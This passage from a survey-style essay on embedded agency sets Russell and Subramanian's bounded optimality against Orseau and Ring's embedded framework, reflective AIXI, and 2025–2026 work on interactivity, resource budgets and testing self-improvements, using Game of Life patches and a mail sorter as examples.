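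M can be recovered in some worlds. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents inside worlds like the Game of Life, where each cell depends only on its neighbours and the whole can carry out any computation. It proves that the usual picture of an agent exchanging percepts and actions with an environment is correct if the agent's inputs include everything outside it that can affect its internal state over a chosen number of steps. For a patch of 10 by 10 cells, that means the surrounding ring of 44 cells for one step, or the two surrounding rings, 96 cells in total, for two steps.

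This lets us translate a patch of the Game of Life into Russell and Subramanian's terms. M is the rule of the game applied to the patch, a program is an initial pattern, the percept is the state of the surrounding ring, and the action is the state of the cells at the patch's edge. A glider that destroys the heart is a percept with a fatal effect on the internal state. Russell and Subramanian's utility function scores only the environment, so the edge would have to show whether the heart is intact. The best initial pattern is then a bounded-optimal program in the original sense.

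The translation works only while the agent stays in its patch. If the agent can move, grow or build a copy of itself elsewhere, the patch must include everywhere it might reach, and there may eventually be no environment left outside the patch. Choosing the best first program is therefore bounded optimality when there is a stable boundary, and a generalisation of it otherwise.

Demski and Garrabrant object that Orseau and Ring's approach requires a kind of super-intelligent designer who thinks about reality from outside and selects an agent to place in it. An embedded agent cannot step outside its universe. Orseau and Ring partly anticipated this objection, writing that only the processes that define the first program exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment.

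The same objection applies to bounded optimality, which also leaves the choice to a designer outside the agent. Either definition could still be right as a standard for judging programs, but neither explains how a program inside the world should reason, which Demski and Garrabrant want a theory to do. Soares, in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, divides that task in two. The agent must infer from its percepts a universe that contains and computes the agent, and must then learn to achieve goals there.

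Wyeth and Hutter accept that Orseau and Ring's most extreme model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The heart example partly supports them. The definition identifies the best pattern but doesn't help find it among the 2^10,000 possible patterns of 10,000 cells. Orseau and Ring concede that for narrow tasks their framework may be a step backward from Russell's, because it makes the agent's actions harder to see.

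### Work on embedded agents in 2025 and 2026

Recent theories tend either to place the agent inside its world or to limit its computation, and few do both. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so two copies can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The theory does not limit the agents' computation, because it keeps their predictions about one another consistent by using reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that consult them.

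Wyeth and Hutter regard an earlier agent based on these oracles, reflective AIXI, as an excellent approach to embeddedness. However, it has a serious limitation: it assumes unbounded computation, so it is unclear how it would deal with self-improvement. They also tested a simpler idea, in which an AIXI-like agent uses one universal predictor for both its actions and its percepts. Even in a very simple environment, where each reward repeats the last action, the probability that the predictor gives the true rewards shrinks to zero for some sequences of actions. The agent might never produce these sequences, so the result does not prove that it would behave badly.

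Lewandowski and colleagues combine embedding with limited capacity. An agent that occupies a finite part of its world has finitely many internal states, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it cannot produce. They propose that such an agent should seek *interactivity*, which is the length of the shortest program that generates its future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest one that does so given its past behaviour. Interactivity is close to zero for an agent that repeats one action forever, because both programs are short, and for one that acts at random, because its past behaviour doesn't make the program shorter.

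No general method can calculate these lengths, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped, and prove that an agent that maximizes the difference does worse if it stops learning. This resembles Russell and Subramanian's suggestion that a small program may have to keep rewriting itself, but much of the conclusion follows from how the objective is defined. If the predictor stops changing, the two sets of errors are the same and the score is zero by definition. The theorem doesn't show that a mail sorter has to keep learning to sort well.

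In their experiment, each agent observed only its own actions. Deep networks of purely linear units sustained their interactivity and gained more as depth increased, while a standard nonlinear network collapsed. The agents had no outside world, so the experiment tested their ability to keep adapting, not their ability to survive in an environment that could damage them.

*Artificial Agency Program* (2026) also treats AI systems as embedded agents with limited resources. It places budgets for observation, action, computation and memory in a single objective, so a designer can weigh, for example, more observation against more computation. It presents this as a research programme open to sharper theory and experiments.

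*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) counts reading percepts, choosing computations and updating beliefs as parts of an agent's work, and notes that building a resource can be worthwhile because of the later decisions it supports. That could describe a sorter that spends time building a better table for itself. But each comparison between agents fixes the system's boundary and storage capacity beforehand, so the comparisons don't cover an agent that extends itself into its surroundings.

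*The Self-Improvement Problem* extends its results about testing updates to cover agents that interact with an environment. A program can calculate the expected reward exactly if the numbers of possible actions and percepts are finite, the run has a fixed length, the environment's probabilities and rewards are computable fractions, and computation per step is limited. However, the score must depend only on the function a program computes, not on its code. This requirement excludes the sorter that overheats and Orseau and Ring's hostile environment, which gives different rewards to two programs that behave identically.
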